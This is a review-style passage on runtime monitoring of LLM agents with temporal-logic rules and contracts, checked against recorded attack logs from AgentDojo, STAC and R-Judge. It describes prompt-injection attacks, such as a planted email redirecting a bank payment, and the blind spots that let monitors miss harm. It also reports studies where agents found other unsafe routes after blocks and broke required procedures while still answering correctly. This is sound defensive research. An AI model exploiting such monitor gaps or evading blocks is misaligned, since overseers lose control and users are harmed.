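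The mapping also has to get the timing right. A single call can make several facts true at once, for example by opening a data channel and giving a record a new location. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents for military staff work, therefore gives them all the same timestamp. If a monitor gave each fact its own step, an approval from three calls ago might appear to be nine steps old and count as expired. The paper also places the mapping between the agent and its tools, so a manipulated agent can't misreport its own actions.

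Logs should record attempted and completed actions as separate events. Suppose an agent requests a deletion without approval and the software refuses. The log then permanently violates "the agent never requests an unapproved deletion", but it still satisfies "no unapproved deletion takes place". Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that a live monitor for the first rule may keep blocking every later request, including approved ones.

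### Order and provenance

Kekatos and colleagues compare two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the lookup returns the supplier's account number, and the payment goes to that account. In the second, an attacker has planted an instruction in an email, and the payment goes to an account number that appears only in that email. This attack, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text it reads, is called prompt injection.

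The payment call alone isn't enough to tell which run is the attack, since paying people is the agent's job. The runs differ in where the account number came from. Order also matters, because the same two calls occur whether an approval comes before or after a deletion.

### One rule on a four-call log

In first-order temporal logic, the rule that an agent must not destroy anything without earlier approval for that object is

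$$G\; \forall o.\; \text{destructive}(o) \rightarrow O\, \text{approved}(o).$$

One of the logs that Kekatos and colleagues use contains four calls. Suppose for illustration that the confirmation and the deletion both concerned record 17.

| Call | Tool | Typed event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_db | None |
| 2 | read | None |
| 3 | confirm_for_deletion | approved(17) |
| 4 | delete | destructive(17) |

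The approval at call 3 and the deletion at call 4 concern the same record, so the log satisfies the rule. If call 4 had deleted record 71 instead, the monitor would have reported a violation.

The study's general version of the rule is weaker because its events include only the log number. Any approval in a log therefore covers every later action in that log, so the deletion of record 71 would satisfy the rule.

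The log comes from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. The benchmark therefore counts the deletion as harmful, although the agent called a confirmation tool first. The entry for call 3 shows that the agent called this tool, but not that a person agreed to anything. Ferrando similarly argues that a model's written statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval.

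### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of this form, which require prior approval for destroying data, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. They then checked existing logs against the rules without running any agent.

Besides STAC, they used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and R-Judge, a set of agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo results below are for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they don't describe current agents.

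| Logs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, Slack messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| AgentDojo, office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attacks | No harmless runs in the set |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 unsafe records | 16.3% of 270 |

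Across the 22 models with AgentDojo logs, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

Four programs flagged the same 347 attacks in STAC: the researchers' own checker, MonPoly, VeriMon (a verified version of MonPoly) and the independently developed monitor DejaVu. A calculation error is therefore very unlikely, but all four read the same mapped events, so an error in the mapping would affect all of them. Most of the other 136 attacks end in an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule or a calendar entry.

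When attacks are rare, most of the runs that the rules flag would be false alarms. Suppose that 1 run in 100 contains a successful attack and the others resemble the harmless AgentDojo runs. Out of 10,000 runs, the rules would flag about 70 attacks and 2,900 harmless runs, so about one flagged run in 42 would be an attack. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing logs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

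In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. However, the rules also fire on harmless runs, so a legitimate step in the user's task may have triggered an early warning. A recorded run also cannot show what the agent would have done after a block. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study.

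### Why the rules reduced to action types

The five rules ask for an earlier approval, but the logs contain almost none. Tool names indicate an approval in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC attacks and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. If a log contains no approval, then $O\,\text{approved}(o)$ is false at every moment, and the rule about destructive actions becomes

$$G\; \forall o.\; \neg\text{destructive}(o).$$

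This forbids every destructive action. A simple list of suspicious tool names would give the same verdicts, so the results provide little evidence about the value of temporal logic.

In AgentDojo, the user could not have approved a proposed action, because each run contains exactly one user message, which sets the task. STAC allows several user messages. A search of those messages, rather than the tool names, found permission in 39 attacks, but it came before the harmful step in only 3.

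For comparison, they searched τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests under a written policy. The policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent changes anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| Average number of user messages | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with approval before the relevant action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

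None of the 26 tools in τ-bench handles user approval, so approvals appear only in users' messages. A monitor that reads only tool calls would miss all of them.

The agent changed something in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, and the search found a prior approval in about 59% of those. In the rest of those runs, either the agent broke the policy or the user agreed in words that the search didn't recognise. τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would detect with better logs.

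The AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge logs also lack timestamps, so a monitor can't use them to check whether an approval has expired. Kekatos and colleagues tested expiry rules on logs they had written themselves. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for an export 48 hours after consent. These tests show that the rule works as intended, but not how often real agents rely on expired consent.

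### Payments to known payees

Some logs do contain enough information to check provenance. For the banking agent, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on moving money with

$$G\; \forall p.\; \text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow O\, \text{known\_payee}(p).$$

A payee becomes known when its account number appears in a sender or recipient field of earlier account data. An account number in the body of an email doesn't count.

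GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, of which the old rule flagged 11 (44.0%) and the new rule flagged 6 (24.0%). The new rule also caught fewer of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, 70.0% compared with 79.2%. Across all the recorded models, it flagged 75 fewer of the 700 harmless banking runs. The new rule can't add false alarms, because it flags only transfers that the old rule would also have flagged.

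A similar rule for emails requires the recipient to appear in the user's contacts or calendar. It reduced the false-alarm rate on office runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, but detection also fell, from 42.5% to 39.2%.

These figures are for individual rules. Applying both refinements within the full set of five rules reduced the share of harmless runs flagged across the four AgentDojo suites only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because the other rules still fired. The payee rule also flags a legitimate first payment to a new supplier. It could permit such payments only if the log recorded an approval linked to the payee and the amount.

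Untrusted text can falsify a log's record of where a value came from. The weakness that Kekatos and colleagues tested disappeared when values were accepted as known only if they came from a lookup the agent had issued, and this restriction did not change detection or false alarms.

### Errors in the event mapping

A correct monitor gives the wrong answer if the mapping misclassifies a call. The first version of the keyword list included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched the end of "Slack". The program therefore treated all 595 calls to invite_user_to_slack and remove_user_from_slack as approvals, and each one suppressed the rules for the rest of its run. Another keyword, "transaction", made the program classify looking up past payments as moving money.

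Kekatos and colleagues corrected these errors after their first results. Detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

They then compared the corrected mapping with hand-made labels for 54 tools, and the two matched exactly for 47. When they replaced the mapping's classes for these tools with the hand-made labels, detection rose to 79.9% and false alarms to 43.9%. A more cautious mapping, which ignored tools that fitted several classes, gave 69.0% detection and 26.0% false alarms. The rates changed with the mapping even though the formulas and logs stayed the same, so anyone publishing such rates should publish the mapping too.

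### What a log needs to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose a format with twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Checking deadlines and expired approvals |
| actor, tool, action | Identifying who did what |
| object, recipient | Matching an approval to a file or payee |
| source, trust_domain | Checking where a value came from and whether to trust it |
| approval_id | Linking an action to its approval |
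| session_id | Checking whether a contact was known before the session began |
| state_before, state_after | Checking what the call changed |

They note that the software running the tools has all this information at the time of the call, so recording it would add little overhead. But an approval field stays empty if users never get the chance to approve anything. The format also has no separate field for whether a call was completed or refused. If the state is the same before and after a deletion request, the call may have been refused, or the tool may have failed.

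Ferrando gives a general test of whether a log contains enough for a particular rule. Let $\tau$ be the full history of events, $\text{obs}(\tau)$ the part the monitor sees, and $b(\tau)$ the correct verdict. The monitor can always be right if and only if, for all possible histories $\tau$ and $\tau'$,

$$\text{obs}(\tau) = \text{obs}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau').$$

A monitor can return the correct verdict for every history if and only if all histories that look the same to it have the same correct verdict. If two such histories have different correct verdicts, the monitor gets at least one of them wrong because it returns the same verdict for both.

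Ferrando tested this with an agent that may send a report about an incident only after approval for that incident. A second monitor checked the report's contents and destination. The test cases contained eight requests to send a report, two of them permissible. With complete information, the monitors allowed those two and blocked the other six. When he removed the incident numbers from the approval monitor's view, approval for incident A also covered a report about incident B, so one forbidden report went out. When he instead hid the approvals, which another part of the system recorded, the monitors blocked both permissible reports.

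Removing irrelevant entries can also change a verdict. If an approval is valid for six steps, deleting diagnostic calls from the log makes the approval seem more recent than it was. Using timestamps instead of counting steps avoids this problem.

### Correct results from incorrect procedures

Agents can reach the right result without following the required procedure. Elkoussy and Perez measured this on artificial tasks with simple arithmetic tools. Each task comes with rules about which tools to call, how often, with what arguments and in what order. The compliance score is

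$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

The table shows four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Checks on number of calls passed | Checks on overall order passed | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.3% | 62.2% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 88.9% | 68.6% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.0% | 15.3% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
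| Gemma-4-26B | 87.2% | 11.1% | 0.617 | 32.5% |

Order was the weakest category for all seven models. Some violations may not have been dangerous, because some models made calls in parallel that the rules required in sequence. A model can also score high despite a serious violation. In one task the rule weights add up to 46.5, so breaking a rule of weight 1 would still leave a score of 0.98. For a safety requirement, the verdict on each rule is more informative than the average.

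Elkoussy and Perez also checked the provenance of answers about program code by requiring every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in the result of some tool call. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those answers met the requirement. The model may have remembered the code from training. However, a refusal that mentions no names meets the requirement vacuously, and a false statement can meet it by combining recorded names.

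In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write rules as contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. Their tool builds on software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the researchers work.

They checked 37 policy rules on 4,464 logs from τ²-bench, which also contains customer-service tasks. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but it completed none four times without breaking a rule. Almost all of this gap came from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which the model broke in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains four times with no violation. Compliance rates therefore need to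 be broken down by rule, since few people would consider this violation as serious as an unauthorised refund.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo logs from 22 models. Their contracts would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%, compared with 29.3% for the five general rules. However, the contracts used each task's reference solution to determine which recipients were legitimate, and an operator rarely has a reference solution for a new request.

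In another benchmark, the contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Replacing the most influential predicate with its correct value raised this only to 75.4%. Most of the remaining misses came from situations that no contract covered, so improving the mapping would have helped little.

A language model drafted these contracts and people reviewed them. Review matters because a wrong formula can look plausible. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. The error rate for translations into temporal logic may differ.

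### Free text, intentions and unrecorded effects

An email with dangerous medical advice and a harmless one can produce the same event, send(recipient). This is the main reason the five general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records in R-Judge. Most of the unsafe records involve leaked private information, misinformation or unsafe advice, and their sequence of actions often looks normal.

Xiao and colleagues report much better results on R-Judge. Their contracts found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe, compared with about 62% of those flagged by the five general rules. But the contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risk types, and their predicates can also search messages for particular patterns. It is unclear how well the contracts would detect risks that aren't on the list. The records they missed were harmful because of what the text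 meant, which a pattern search can't reliably determine.

Intentions are also missing from the log. In their paper on military agents, Kekatos and colleagues describe an aircraft that flies under a protective medical marking. The cargo field in its manifest contains only the word "cargo", but the notes mention ammunition. A monitor that reads the notes can establish that the marking is improper and refuse permission to cross the front line. It can't determine from these entries whether anyone meant to deceive the enemy, which would be a more serious offence. A requirement that a monitor checks should therefore refer to the cargo and the marking rather than to deception.

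Some harm involves no suspicious tool call. Of the AgentDojo attacks that the contracts missed, 82% only distracted the agent from its task or influenced its written answer. The other 18% used tools with arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

The log may also omit what happens after a call. If an agent delegates a task to an agent at another company, its own log may contain the request and a few status updates, but not the other agent's actions. The same can happen on a single computer when an agent runs a script that deletes a folder. The log contains the call that started the script but no deletion, so it satisfies the rule on approved deletions vacuously. To catch this, the operator would also have to log deletions at the file-system level.
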